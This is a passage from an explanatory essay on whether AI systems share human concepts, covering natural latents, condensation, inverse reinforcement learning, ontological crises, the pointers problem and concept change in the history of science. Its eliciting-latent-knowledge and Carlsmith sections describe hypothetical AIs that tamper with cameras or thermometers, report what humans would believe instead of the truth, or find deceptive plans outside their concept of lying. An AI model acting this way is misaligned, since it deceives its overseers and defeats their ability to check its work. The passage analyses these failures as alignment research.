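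A given set of observations may also have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if some quantity can be determined with certainty from each part alone, and the parts are independent once that quantity is known. Two single flips of Carol's coin have no exact natural latent, because the coin's bias explains the dependence between them but one flip gives very little information about the bias. Much of what people care about may be like this. For example, two glimpses of a friend might both depend on whether she is happy, but neither may be enough to tell whether she is.

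How often approximate natural latents exist depends partly on the definition. A looser, "stochastic" definition allows a natural latent to contain irrelevant random noise, which makes natural latents easier to look for in data. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025) was meant to prove that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, a stricter, deterministic one exists too, with a comparable error. A step in the proof was invalid, and attempts to repair it failed. *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic* presented a new proof in August 2026. The new proof makes the result more useful, but researchers still have to find natural latents of either kind in the data they care about.

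Wentworth and Lorell also suggest why minds might converge on natural latents without trying to communicate. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates between the parts, so a system with limited capacity to pass on information would tend to represent it. It is also the largest variable that every part reveals, so a system that must cope with missing or faulty inputs would tend to track it. They offer this as intuition and have not proved it, although the strong form of the hypothesis depends on this step most.

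One of the researchers who proved the theorem warned that anyone trying to apply it directly to language models is probably deeply confused about natural abstractions and about language. The theorem concerns agents with explicit latent variables, and a language model's activations are not labelled as such variables. Critics had also objected in 2023 that the theory's results did not cover how a system encodes its abstractions, and that it was unclear whether the research was getting closer to major empirical tests.

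*Concept Component Analysis* (2026) has a theorem that does apply to language models, but it starts from much stronger assumptions. It assumes that a set of true latent concepts generates the text, that the context a model reads almost completely reveals these concepts, and that the possible next words are varied enough. Then each of the model's internal representations is a weighted sum with one term per concept, and each term reflects how probable that concept's possible values are given the context. This could help researchers separate the concepts inside a model, but it can't show that different minds must share concepts, because it assumes that there is one true set.

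### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) derives shared concepts from the problem of organizing information so that it is easy to look up. Abram Demski's *Condensation* (2025), a review of the theory, explains it with an information desk. The clerks have notebooks, each labelled with the questions it helps to answer. A visitor may ask several questions at once, and the clerk must fetch every notebook whose label matches any of them. The less text the clerk has to fetch in total, the better the notebooks are organized.

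Squeezing everything into one notebook would save space, but the clerk would have to fetch all of it for every question. A separate notebook for each question would repeat whatever the answers have in common. It is often more efficient to put shared information in its own notebook. For example, fluid mechanics and population dynamics both use differential equations, so one notebook on differential equations can serve both.

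*Elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) gives a small numerical example. A fair coin flip determines the topic, either animals or tools. Each of three words is then chosen at random from two on that topic, "cat" and "dog" or "hammer" and "saw". The topic takes one bit and each word takes one more, for a total of four. The table shows how many bits a clerk would have to read under three filing systems.

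| Filing system | Words 1 and 2 | Words 2 and 3 | All three words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each whole word filed separately | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Topic filed under words 2 and 3 only | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Topic filed under all three words | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Fewest bits possible | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Only the system that files the topic under all three words reaches the minimum every time. If a system files the topic under only words 2 and 3, its entry for word 1 has to repeat the topic, so a clerk who looks up words 1 and 2 reads it twice.

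Eisenstat proved that two filing systems must largely agree if both reach the minimum for every question. Any concept in one system, together with all the broader concepts that apply to the same items, determines the matching group of concepts in the other. A more complicated version of the theorem covers systems that come close to the minimum, where some of a concept's information may be in neighbouring concepts instead.

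Gillen and Chiang compare the two theories in *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (2026). Condensation can be perfect only if each shared concept is recoverable from any single item it applies to, which is the redundancy condition again. In Kirchner's example, "cat" alone is enough to show that the topic is animals. If both lists included "crane", which is both a bird and a machine, that word alone would not be enough to show the topic. Gillen and Chiang show that any natural latent can be turned into a simple condensation with at most twice the error, and that the agreement between two natural latents is a special case of Eisenstat's theorem.

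Condensation can also describe concepts at several levels. Gillen and Chiang give an example with 36 points on a plane, in four clusters that form two groups. A good filing system has separate entries for the shape that all the clusters share, the position of each group and the position of each cluster. A model that predicts each point from all the earlier ones can describe the whole sequence as compactly as possible, but it does badly on questions about a few points because it has to look up many others to answer them. Condensation therefore favours the model with recognizable concepts, even though both models can describe the data equally well.

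But condensation has some of the same weaknesses as natural latents. It ignores the amount of computation required, and Demski notes that for some data no filing system comes close to the minimum for every question. He also finds the rule for fetching notebooks artificial, although the results depend on it. The two agents also have to start with the same list of questions. Eisenstat avoids calling the starting variables "observations", because dividing observations into variables already imposes a conceptual scheme on them.

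In *Research directions in condensation* (2026), Eisenstat suspects that his stricter conditions fail for many natural examples, such as the colours at different points in a visual scene. The position of a tree and the shape of one of its branches are different concepts, but they overlap in scale and are hard to separate mathematically.

Eisenstat also describes a case where we shouldn't expect an exact match. Suppose someone moves one step left or right at random, many times. To summarize the path, one analyst might record the position halfway through, then at the midpoint of each half, and so on. Another might divide the path at different points and summarize it equally well. The recorded positions don't match one to one, but a few from one summary nearly determine each position in the other. English "blue" is related to Russian *siniy* and *goluboy* in a similar way. This kind of agreement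 is enough if we want AI concepts to be translatable, but not if we want them to be the same as ours.

Kirchner first tested the theory on small language models, including GPT-2. He compared several ways of extracting features from their activations and scored each by how efficiently its features could be used to answer questions about the text. On artificial data with known concepts, a sparse autoencoder, which looks for features that are rarely active, got 86% of the way to the best possible score. It also did best on the openings of children's stories, where its top feature responded to "once upon a time there was a".

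An older method that looks for the broadest patterns of variation did best when the shared concept was which of fifty words had come first. On random stretches of web text, no method did noticeably better than storing each word separately. Kirchner points out that none of this tests Eisenstat's central claim. Testing it would mean checking whether two different filing systems with good scores contain the same concepts.

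### Are the minds alike, or is the world simple?

*Abstractions are not Natural* (2024) argues that when minds share concepts, this is almost entirely because the minds are similar. A system with a black-and-white camera won't form the concept of blue, however well it learns. A system with unlimited memory may not need concepts, because it can store the right action for every situation. Honeybees have a concept for the dance that signals nectar forty metres away, but people learned it only through years of study, which they undertook because they wanted to understand bees. If two minds must have similar senses, surroundings, limits and goals before they agree, the natural abstraction hypothesis is close to the claim that similar minds think alike.

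A defender of the hypothesis replied that differences in senses matter less as minds become more capable. People cannot see radio waves or infrared light, but they found both concepts useful once their science was advanced enough. Minds don't need the same goals either, as long as their goals reward general abilities. On this view, each environment has a definite set of natural concepts. Weaker minds use different parts of that set, and a fully general mind would need nearly all of it. Other concepts are possible but less efficient to use. This view is close to the weak form of the hypothesis for limited minds and to the strong form for very capable ones.

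The objection about goals is harder to answer. *Abstractions are not Natural* describes two identical systems that play a game on a six-by-six grid of squares, each black or white at random. One scores points for making the top half black and the bottom half white, the other for making the inner sixteen squares black and the outer rim white. If both have limited memory, the first will probably form the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", and the second "middle" and "rim".

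Neither pair of concepts is a natural latent of the starting grid. The colours are random, so no square carries information about any other, and there is no dependence for a latent variable to explain. The concepts are useful only because of what each system is trying to do. The game shows that theorems about prediction leave out concepts that depend on goals, which is one of the areas where Yudkowsky expects AI systems to differ from people. A defender can fairly reply that the game is too narrow to reward general abilities.

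## Value learning when concepts differ

In the game on the grid of squares, each system's goal determined which concepts were useful to it. Goals also depend on concepts. The rule about pedestrians protects only the people a system counts as pedestrians. A system that counted any signature as consent could obey a rule that doctors must ask for consent and still let a surgeon operate on someone who had signed a form they couldn't read.

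Many researchers want AI systems to work out what people value, so that nobody has to write it all down. This approach, called value learning, can fail when a system's concepts differ from people's. The system may misinterpret people's behaviour because they understand their situation differently from how the system represents it. It may also have no concept that matches what they care about.

### Inferring what someone wants from what they do

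In reinforcement learning, a system receives numerical rewards and learns to act to collect as much reward as it can. In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer watches someone act and infers which rewards would explain their actions. The usual reason for doing this, given in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), is that writing a suitable reward function by hand can be extremely hard for complex tasks. People similarly guess each other's goals all the time from what they do and say, as *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) points out.

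An inferred reward is useful because it carries over to new situations. In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (2023), Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues give the example of someone who avoids spinach at home. An observer who infers that this person dislikes spinach can predict what they will order in a restaurant.

The formal setting has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function R and a transition function T, which gives the probability of each next state after each action. The observer sees a record ζ of someone's states and actions and applies Bayes' rule, where ∝ means "is proportional to":

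P(R | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R) × P(R)

P(R) is how plausible the observer found these rewards beforehand. P(ζ | R) is how likely the person would be to act this way if they wanted those rewards. To calculate it, the observer usually assumes that the person plans well, apart from some random error, and knows how the task works.

Rane and colleagues drop the assumption that the person knows how the task works. People often plan with a simplified picture of their situation, which the researchers call a construal. For example, someone who doesn't know about bike lanes might stand in one, and an observer who assumed they did know might conclude that they wanted a bicycle to hit them. The proposed remedy is to infer the person's rewards together with their picture of the task, written T̃:

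P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) × P(R, T̃)

### A small example of the error

Rane and colleagues imagine Alice, who is looking for coffee. She prefers a bakery in a closed courtyard, which she can reach only by walking through an unlocked building. If she thinks the building is locked, she will go to a fast-food restaurant instead.

An invented example shows how an observer could go wrong. Suppose that when Alice thinks she can reach both places, she goes to the one she prefers 95% of the time. When she thinks she can reach only one, she always goes there. On two mornings she buys fast food. On the third, someone has left the courtyard gate open to the street, and she goes to the bakery. The observer starts out considering all four combinations of preference and knowledge equally likely. The table shows how probable Alice's behaviour is under each.

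| Alice's preference and knowledge | Fast food on two mornings | Bakery when the gate is open | All three mornings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers the bakery, knows the shortcut | 0.0025 | 0.95 | 0.0024 |
| Prefers the bakery, doesn't know it | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Prefers fast food, knows the shortcut | 0.9025 | 0.05 | 0.045 |
| Prefers fast food, doesn't know it | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

An observer who assumes that Alice knows the shortcut compares only the two rows where she does, and ends up 95% sure that she prefers fast food. An observer who considers all four rows ends up 91% sure that she prefers the bakery.

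The third morning makes a large difference. After the first two mornings, the observer who considered every row would still have put the chance that Alice prefers fast food at 65%, while the other would have been 99.7% sure of it. Joint inference can keep an observer from becoming too confident, but it can't separate preference from ignorance until the person does something that distinguishes them. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) treats this as a general problem, in which behaviour only partly determines an agent's rewards and its model of the world.

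Rane and colleagues also give a limit on how much the error can cost. They compare how well two observers would perform in the real task after learning from the same person, one of whom allows for a simplified picture and one of whom doesn't:

difference in performance ≤ γ × M × d / (1 − γ)²

Here M is the size of the largest reward, d is the greatest mismatch between the real task and the person's picture of it, and γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of each step's reward relative to the previous step's. When γ is 0.9, the limit is 90 × M × d, and when γ is 0.99, it is 9,900 × M × d. Small misunderstandings could therefore be very harmful in tasks where the distant future matters.

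But this is only an upper limit, and often a loose one. If Alice wrongly thinks that a door is locked, *d* is 2, so with γ at 0.9 the limit is 180 × M. Total reward in that task always lies between −10 × M and 10 × M, so no two ways of acting could differ by more than 20 × M. The formula allows for severe errors, but experiments are needed to show whether they happen.

### The maze experiments

Rane and colleagues turned Alice's problem into mazes on a grid. Each maze had a pink goal, a yellow goal and several blue blocks, each three squares wide and three high. Dark blue squares were impassable, but people could walk through the light blue ones, called notches. The researchers simulated four people, who preferred either the pink or the yellow goal and either understood the notches or treated every block as solid. Each simulated person walked through three mazes.

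The hard case was the person who preferred pink but didn't understand the notches. They could reach the pink goal in only one of the three mazes and went to yellow in the other two. A program that inferred only rewards confidently but wrongly concluded that the person preferred yellow, while one that inferred rewards and construals together got the preference right. The two programs did about equally well when the person understood the notches.

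The researchers then showed the same walks to 100 people and asked two true-or-false questions about each simulated walker: whether they had realized they could walk through notches, and whether they preferred pink. In the hard case, 70% of participants got the preference right, compared with 98% or 99% in the other three. Participants' answers correlated at 0.97 with the joint program's and 0.76 with the rewards-only program's. Each correlation uses only four points, one for each walker, so the 70% is better evidence that people allow for what others fail to notice.

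Even that result came with some help, since the instructions told participants that notches are hard to see and that walkers always choose their preferred goal if they think they can reach it. The joint program's designers had also specified which misunderstanding it should look for. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that this would be inadequate in real life, where people can misunderstand a situation in countless ways. For example, someone who doesn't apply for financial support may not want it or may not know they are eligible.

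*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that estimates both what people want and how hard they find it to gather information. People also learn, so Alice might discover the shortcut next week. According to *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, earlier work on modelling human feedback generally assumed that a person's way of acting stays the same.

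The maze results support a weaker requirement than the paper's title suggests. The successful program had the true layout of the maze throughout. It needed an accurate model of the person's concepts, but it didn't have to use those concepts in its own planning.

### When an AI's own picture of the world changes

An AI system may also replace its own concepts after people have used them to give it a goal. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), Peter de Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. He imagines an agent that knows classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature. Its programmers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, where atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear in the agent's model at all. The agent can no longer use its goal to judge which states of the world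 are better.

One way to avoid this problem is to define the goal by the agent's sensor readings, which keep their meaning when its theory changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people care about the region's temperature, and an agent that cared only about the reading might tamper with the thermometer.

He proposes translating the goal instead. For each state in the new model, a map gives the probability that it corresponds to each state in the old one. The value of a new state is then the average value of the old states, weighted by those probabilities.

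To find a good map from the new model to the old, de Blanc also looks for a map back. If the agent translates a state from the new model into the old one, predicts an action's effect there, and translates the result back, the answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should also agree about what the sensors will show. A program searches for the pair of maps that comes closest to meeting these conditions.

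De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or in between. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions. In the best of ten runs, the program matched each end of the old corridor with the same end of the new one, and divided the new corridor's middle position about equally between the two old middle positions. The agent therefore still wants to stand at the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

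This was an easy case, because the agent could see when it was at the right-hand end. If its goal had been the second position from the left, the same map would give full value to the second of the five positions and about half value to the third. Neither model shows whether the agent's designers would want that. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. The method also requires both models to be written out in full, which nobody can do for a human mind.

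### The pointers problem

In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth asks how an AI could serve human values when those values are about latent variables in people's own models of the world. People care about things they infer from light and sound, such as whether others are happy. People may also care about strangers their choices will never affect, so their behaviour can't show how much those strangers matter to them.

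People also want these things to be true, not just to believe they are. Suppose an AI shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks which they prefer. Some of these worlds contain a genocide in a remote country. The person notices the genocide, and ranks the world low, only if a picture shows mass graves. The AI might infer that people object to seeing evidence of genocide rather than to genocide itself.

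Asking people to rank the AI's actions would help only if they could foresee the consequences. Some actions might not fit into their understanding of the world at all. Premodern people, for example, might have had no way to make sense of genetic engineering.

Telling the AI to care about the real state of the world isn't enough, because a latent variable in a person's model may not correspond to anything real. Someone might value the happiness of ghosts, for example. The pointers problem is to find what in the world, or in another model of it, corresponds to the latent variables in a person's model, and to define "corresponds". The AI may predict badly if it uses the person's model, but the things the person values may be undefined in the AI's own model.

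Wentworth thinks the problem is solvable for at least some concepts. Even an AI with a very different model could notice that trees form a repeated pattern and that studying one tree helps to predict others. Natural latents offer a mathematical account of such cases, but they can't determine what an AI should do when people care about something that doesn't exist. Someone who leaves out food for ghosts might want to stop after learning that there are none, or might want to keep the custom for its own sake. The right answer depends on what that person would want, and no general method for matching two models could determine that.

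### Translating what an AI knows

Even if an AI's concepts correspond to ours, training may not make it report what it knows in our terms. The Alignment Research Center calls the task of getting such reports "eliciting latent knowledge" and describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI that protects a diamond in a vault. It predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and chooses a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences keep the diamond safe, but others replace it with a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the video correctly, the AI must represent the tampering somehow, even if people watching the video would never notice it.

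The researchers therefore want to give the system a "reporter" that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They can train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and they hope it will learn to translate the AI's knowledge into human terms. For example, if the AI represents what is at each point in space, the reporter could look for the diamond among those points.

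The reporter might instead learn to predict what a person would believe after watching the video. This "human simulator" gives the same answers as an honest translator whenever people judge correctly. It scores better than the translator if the training data contains human mistakes, because it reproduces them. But if the AI later replaces the diamond and fools the camera, the human simulator will answer that the diamond is safe.

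Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to make training favour the translator, including penalizing complicated reporters. A human simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning, whereas a translator needs only something like a dictionary. But the dictionary gets longer as the AI's concepts move further from ours. If the AI models the world as physical fields, counting the people in a room could take several layers of translation, through atoms, molecules and solid objects. The translator could then be more complicated than the simulator, and the penalty would favour the simulator.

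Penalizing slow reporters has a similar problem, although the researchers think it might work with the right training data. They also considered making the reporter answer from an early stage of the AI's calculation, before the AI has worked out what the video will show. This could fail if a thief disables the camera and then steals the diamond later. Once the camera is disabled, the AI can already tell that people will believe the diamond is safe, so a bad reporter can answer before the AI has worked out whether the theft takes place.

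In "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" (2021), Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu doubt that the most likely mismatch is an AI using a deeper theory of physics than ours. An AI might instead predict social trends without referring to what individual people believe or want. They worry most about messy internal processes that people wouldn't recognize as concepts at all. They look for any conceivable case in which a training strategy fails, so their examples show what could go wrong but not how often it would. At the time, they were unsure whether differences in ontology made up 5% or 50% of the remaining difficulty.

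### The AI that sees only quantum fields

Wentworth's imaginary AI that models people as quantum fields shows the same problem in an extreme form. Suppose people train it to give the answers that a wise philosopher would give. While the philosopher is present, the AI can predict every answer from the physics of the room. Later it has to act alone, and "what the philosopher would approve of" must refer to something in its own model. That could be the philosopher's judgement, the vibrations of the air in one place, or the electrical charges in a computer that stored the answers, because all of these fitted the training equally well.

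Rane and colleagues (2024) discuss a similar difficulty that Quine described for people. A linguist hears someone say "gavagai" while pointing towards a rabbit. The word might mean "rabbit", but it might also mean "undetached rabbit part" or "stage in the life of a rabbit", and pointing at more rabbits won't settle which meaning is right.

The quantum-field example faces two good objections. First, to predict what a philosopher will write, the AI would have to extract opinions from its simulation of the philosopher, so training would give it a lot of practice at reading human judgements. Second, no real computer could simulate a person as quantum fields, and any practical system would save an enormous amount of computation by using a shorter description, such as "person". The example shows that perfect predictions don't guarantee that an AI's goals are about the things people had in mind,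 but it doesn't show that any real system has this problem.

### What training on human text provides

Language models learn from a vast amount of human writing, in which people constantly discuss their values. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, argues that these models need to understand "honesty", "helpfulness" and "harmlessness" early on, which makes these concepts more likely to shape their motivations. By contrast, he says, natural selection could not have made early humans care directly about inclusive genetic fitness, because nobody had that concept until recently.

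Having a concept is different from caring about it, as Carlsmith acknowledges. Con artists understand honesty very well. An AI whose training rewarded it for winning people's approval might know exactly what they wanted and still give them something that only looked right. Better understanding therefore doesn't solve one part of the pointers problem, which is making the AI's goals refer to the concepts it has.

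There is evidence that what a model says about values is a poor guide to what it does. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026) gave four mainstream models matching problems as multiple-choice questions and as tasks in a simulated environment. The same model often showed very different priorities in the two formats. A test of verbal understanding therefore can't replace a test of behaviour. The models may still have had the concepts, since people also act differently from how they say they would.

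A value's name is also a poor guide to what training on it will change. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) took 66 values from the constitution Anthropic wrote to describe how its Claude models should behave. They trained four openly available models on one value at a time and measured how this affected the models' adherence to the others, using 11,188 scenarios in which two values conflicted.

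They then tried to predict these side effects from how similar the values were. Similarity between the written descriptions predicted almost nothing, with a correlation of 0.05. Similarity between the models' activations when they applied the values had a correlation of 0.45, out of a possible 0.89 or so. A small language model had judged how similar the descriptions were, and people's judgments might have predicted the side effects better. Still, developers who rely on the wording of a value may not foresee what else their training changes.

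### Do human-like representations make values easier to learn?

A system that learns someone's values from a little feedback has to guess how they feel about everything else. If a person scolds a robot for stealing sweets, the robot should also avoid other kinds of theft without trying them first. Whether it does depends on which actions it treats as similar.

Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested this with descriptions of 50 actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper or paying for a cup of coffee. Some people rated how similar the actions were. Others scored them from 0 to 100 on ten scales, including morality, honesty and fairness. The researchers also collected similarity ratings from 20 language models.

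A simple learning program then used one model's similarities to learn the human scores. In each of 1,000 rounds, it chose one of several actions and received roughly the score people had given that action. It trained on 25 of the actions, then chose among the other 25 without further feedback.

The program usually did better on the new actions when its similarities were closer to people's. For morality, this closeness correlated at 0.63 with the average score of the actions it chose, and at −0.69 with how often it chose actions that people had scored below 50. The correlation with average score was 0.41 for honesty and 0.35 for fairness. For difficulty, though, human-like similarities gave no reliable benefit on new actions. The researchers suspect this is because people differ so much in what they find difficult.

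Models that resemble people more might also be better in other ways, so these correlations alone don't show that the resemblance helped. To test this, the researchers gradually moved each model's similarities towards the human ones, and the program's results improved for every model. In another test, they used similarities based only on the length of each description. The program made 594 bad choices in 1,000 rounds while learning about morality, compared with 38 when it used human similarities. When it had to learn to prefer long descriptions instead, the length-based similarities worked better during practice. Human-like representations are useful for learning human values, but not for every task.

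Sharing human concepts may help less when a system already knows a lot about human values. When nine large language models chose the actions themselves, most made fewer than one immoral choice per run on average. How closely a model's similarity judgments matched people's had a correlation of only 0.1 with its average score. The actions were probably too easy for these models, and all the human scores came from English-speaking internet users in the United States. A harder test, with values that people disagree about, might show a larger benefit.

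### How human-like do an AI's motives need to be?

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that current methods will produce AI systems with strange, inhuman drives, which will lead to catastrophe once the systems are powerful enough. Carlsmith thinks the drives may well be strange but need not lead to catastrophe. He accepts that if a very powerful AI pursued slightly wrong long-term goals as hard as it could, the result might be worthless to people. But he thinks we should build systems that follow instructions and refuse to seize power, and that these can be safe even if their motives are less human-like.

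Carlsmith compares this with recognizing cats. Image classifiers make some mistakes that no person would make, which suggests that their concept of a cat differs from ours. They can still be reliable enough to use, even on pictures unlike those they trained on. He imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout the AI's training but differs from it in some other cases. This AI would be safe as long as the two also agreed in the dangerous situations it actually met. People's concepts of honesty also differ a little, and they often trust each other anyway.

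On this view, how closely an AI's concepts must match ours depends on what it uses them for. Recognizing a cat takes a less exact concept than creating the most cat-like image possible, because a system that searches for an extreme example is likely to find one that fits its concept but not ours. Carlsmith expects refusing dangerous actions to be more like recognizing cats.

The main weakness in this comparison is that cats don't look for gaps in a classifier. An AI with an ambitious task would search through many plans, and a rule against lying would remove only the plans it counted as lies. The search could therefore lead it to deceptive plans that its concept of lying didn't cover. Carlsmith recognizes this danger, and adds that an ontological crisis might change what the AI counts as lying. He also grants that unfamiliar concepts make an AI's behaviour harder to predict, and that the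 AI would need to be much more reliable than an image classifier. He is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that such systems could be safe, but he still considers it extremely dangerous to depend on strange motives in AI systems smarter than people.

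## How science has redrawn its concepts

De Blanc's artificial agent had to keep its goal while it replaced its model of the world. Scientists have often faced a similar problem, because their plans and values were expressed in concepts they were about to give up. Four cases show what scientists gained from new concepts, how hard the concepts were to learn, and what happened to concerns expressed in the old ones.

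### Phlogiston and oxygen

For much of the eighteenth century, most chemists thought that anything that burns contains a substance called phlogiston and releases it when it burns. They said a candle in a closed jar goes out because the air has absorbed all the phlogiston it can hold. They thought metals also contained phlogiston, and lost it when they rusted or when heat turned them into a powder called a calx. Heating a calx with charcoal restored the metal, they believed, because charcoal was rich in phlogiston. The theory grouped burning, rusting and breathing together, as chemists still do, but it wrongly treated metals as compounds and their calxes as simpler substances.

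But a metal gets heavier when it turns into a calx, although it has supposedly lost phlogiston. Some chemists suggested that phlogiston makes things lighter, others that the metal absorbs something else as the phlogiston leaves. In 1774, the English chemist Joseph Priestley heated the red calx of mercury and collected a gas in which candles burned unusually brightly. He called it "dephlogisticated air", because air without phlogiston would absorb more of it from a flame.

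Antoine Lavoisier heard about the gas from Priestley in Paris but interpreted it differently. In his best-known experiment, he heated mercury in 50 cubic inches of air for twelve days. Red calx formed, and 7 or 8 cubic inches of the air disappeared. When he heated the calx more strongly, it gave off about the same volume of Priestley's gas. The mercury had evidently taken the gas from the air. Lavoisier named the gas oxygen and reclassified metals as elements and calxes as compounds of metals with oxygen.

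The two sides could still talk to each other. They could make the gas by the same recipe, and some chemists used its old and new names interchangeably, even though "dephlogisticated" had no equivalent in Lavoisier's system. Lavoisier did his first experiments on burning in 1772 and published his textbook in 1789. Most leading chemists had adopted his system by the end of the century. Priestley understood it well enough to argue against it, but he rejected it until his death in 1804.

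Practical concerns carried over easily. Priestley tested how good air was to breathe by mixing it with another gas and measuring how much the mixture shrank. He thought the test showed how little phlogiston the air contained, and Lavoisier's followers could use the same test to measure oxygen. Religious concerns may not have carried over so well. *Disciplinary Identity And The Chemical Revolution* (2015) describes an older interpretation on which Priestley saw chemistry as part of a unified cosmos filled with God's presence, while Lavoisier saw it as a science that stood on its own. Later historians challenged this interpretation, but if it is right, someone could have translated all of Priestley's experiments into the new terms and still left out much of why they mattered to him.

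### Heat and temperature

Between 1657 and 1667, members of the Accademia del Cimento in Florence did some of the first systematic experiments with thermometers. The psychologists Marianne Wiser and Susan Carey argued in 1983 that these experimenters had one concept where physicists now have two, heat and temperature. Their "heat" had a strength, as temperature does, and a larger body could contain more of it.

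The Scottish chemist Joseph Black separated heat from temperature in 1760. According to *After chemistry and electricity, heat*, he was guided by Daniel Gabriel Fahrenheit's experiment on the different heating effects of water and mercury. In his lectures, Black gave the example of mixing water at 100 degrees with an equal volume of mercury at 150. If heat and temperature were the same, the mixture should settle at 125 degrees, but it settles at 120. The mercury cools by 30 degrees and warms the water by only 20, although the water gains all the heat that the mercury loses. Black concluded that different substances need different amounts of heat to warm by one degree.

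He also found that melting ice absorbs a lot of heat without getting warmer. He pointed out that if a little extra heat were enough to melt ice, every thaw would cause a flood.

Scientists worked with thermometers for about a century before they distinguished heat from temperature, but Black's students learned the distinction in a course of lectures. It was therefore much harder to discover than to teach, although many students today still confuse the two.

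Black's distinction also survived the next change. Many scientists came to think that heat was a weightless fluid called caloric. Michael Fowler of the University of Virginia describes how the French engineer Sadi Carnot used this idea in the 1820s to explain steam engines. Carnot thought that caloric drives an engine by flowing from hot to cold, much as falling water drives a mill. He correctly concluded that the work an engine can get from a given amount of heat has a limit, which depends on the drop in temperature. Physicists gave up caloric around the middle of the century, when they accepted that an engine turns some of its heat into work. But they kept Carnot's limit, and engineers could still use his results.

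### Kuhn and his critics

Thomas Kuhn thought that people on either side of a scientific revolution partly talk past each other. He called their theories incommensurable, a word from geometry for lengths with no common measure, such as the side and diagonal of a square. *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, recounts that the idea came to him as a student, when passages of Aristotle's physics seemed like nonsense. They made sense once he realized that Aristotle's "motion" included growth and other kinds of change, as well as movement from place to place.

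Kuhn later explained the difficulty in terms of classification. Within one theory, he said, two kinds can't overlap unless one includes the other. All dogs are mammals, for example, but no dog is a cat. A new theory often breaks this rule by sorting the same objects into kinds that cut across the old ones. In Ptolemy's astronomy, the Sun was a planet and the Earth was not, while in Copernicus's it was the other way round. An astronomer couldn't add Copernicus's kind "planet" to Ptolemy's vocabulary, because the two kinds would lead to conflicting expectations about the same objects.

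Kuhn denied that this makes theories impossible to compare or understand. He thought people have to learn the old vocabulary from the inside, like a second language, and keep it separate from their own. He often called such theories untranslatable, but they are untranslatable only in a narrow sense, because people can still learn them. They are more like the chess ideas that grandmasters learned from a machine than like a concept nobody could learn.

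He also argued that a scientific revolution can lose explanations as well as gain them. In phlogiston theory, metals were alike because they all contained phlogiston. Lavoisier's chemistry had no comparable explanation, and chemists got a good one only in the twentieth century, from the behaviour of electrons.

The philosopher Philip Kitcher replied that people can often say what earlier scientists were referring to, even when no single modern word matches the old one. In *Genes* (Kitcher, 1982), he points out that speakers may fix what a word refers to by pointing to a sample, giving a description, or meaning whatever other people mean by it. Chemists first used "acid" for certain familiar substances, and later described acids as compounds that can supply hydrogen ions.

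On this account, Priestley was referring to oxygen when he reported breathing dephlogisticated air, because that was the gas in his apparatus, but to nothing when he meant "air with its phlogiston removed". But many of his sentences could be read either way, and it is hard to find a rule that sorts them. Ladyman (2011), in *Structural realism versus standard scientific realism*, adds that phlogiston theory described some real causal structure even though phlogiston didn't exist. For example, it correctly linked burning to rusting.

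Kitcher also shows how a concept can change completely while each stage overlaps with the one before. Scientists add some ways of fixing a word's reference and drop others, until none of the original ways remain. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to follow an AI system's concepts as they develop, but less so for people who meet only the finished system. These cases also fit Davidson's point that people can recognize differences in concepts only against a background of agreement, since the rival chemists agreed about nearly everything in the laboratory.

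### Simultaneity and mass

Before 1905, physicists assumed that all observers would agree on whether two distant events happened at the same time. This conflicted with evidence that light has the same speed for every observer. James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism gave light a single speed, and experiments found no effect of the Earth's motion on it. Albert Einstein kept the constant speed of light and gave up the assumption that simultaneity is the same for everyone.

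He explained why with a moving train. Suppose lightning strikes the track at both ends of the train, and someone standing beside the track, halfway between the marks, sees the two flashes together. This person correctly concludes that the strikes were simultaneous. A passenger in the middle of the train is moving towards the front flash and meets it first. Light travels at the same speed in both directions for her too, and she is halfway between the ends of the train, so she correctly concludes that the front strike happened first.

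The old concept had worked well because the disagreement is usually tiny. If the strikes are 300 metres apart and the train travels at 108 kilometres an hour, the two people disagree by about a tenth of a trillionth of a second. Relativity made no practical difference to timetables or alibis, which still rely on people being in certain places at the same time.

In Newton's physics, a body has the same mass however fast it moves, and the mass of a whole is the sum of the masses of its parts. Kuhn argued that Einstein's "mass" refers to something else, because mass in Einstein's sense can be converted into energy. In his view, physicists who claim to derive Newton's laws from relativity are deriving different laws stated in the same words.

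Rivadulla (2004), in *The Newtonian Limit of Relativity Theory and the Rationality of Theory Change*, replies that "mass" kept its reference. Observers who move at different speeds disagree about a body's energy E and its momentum p, but they all get the same mass m from

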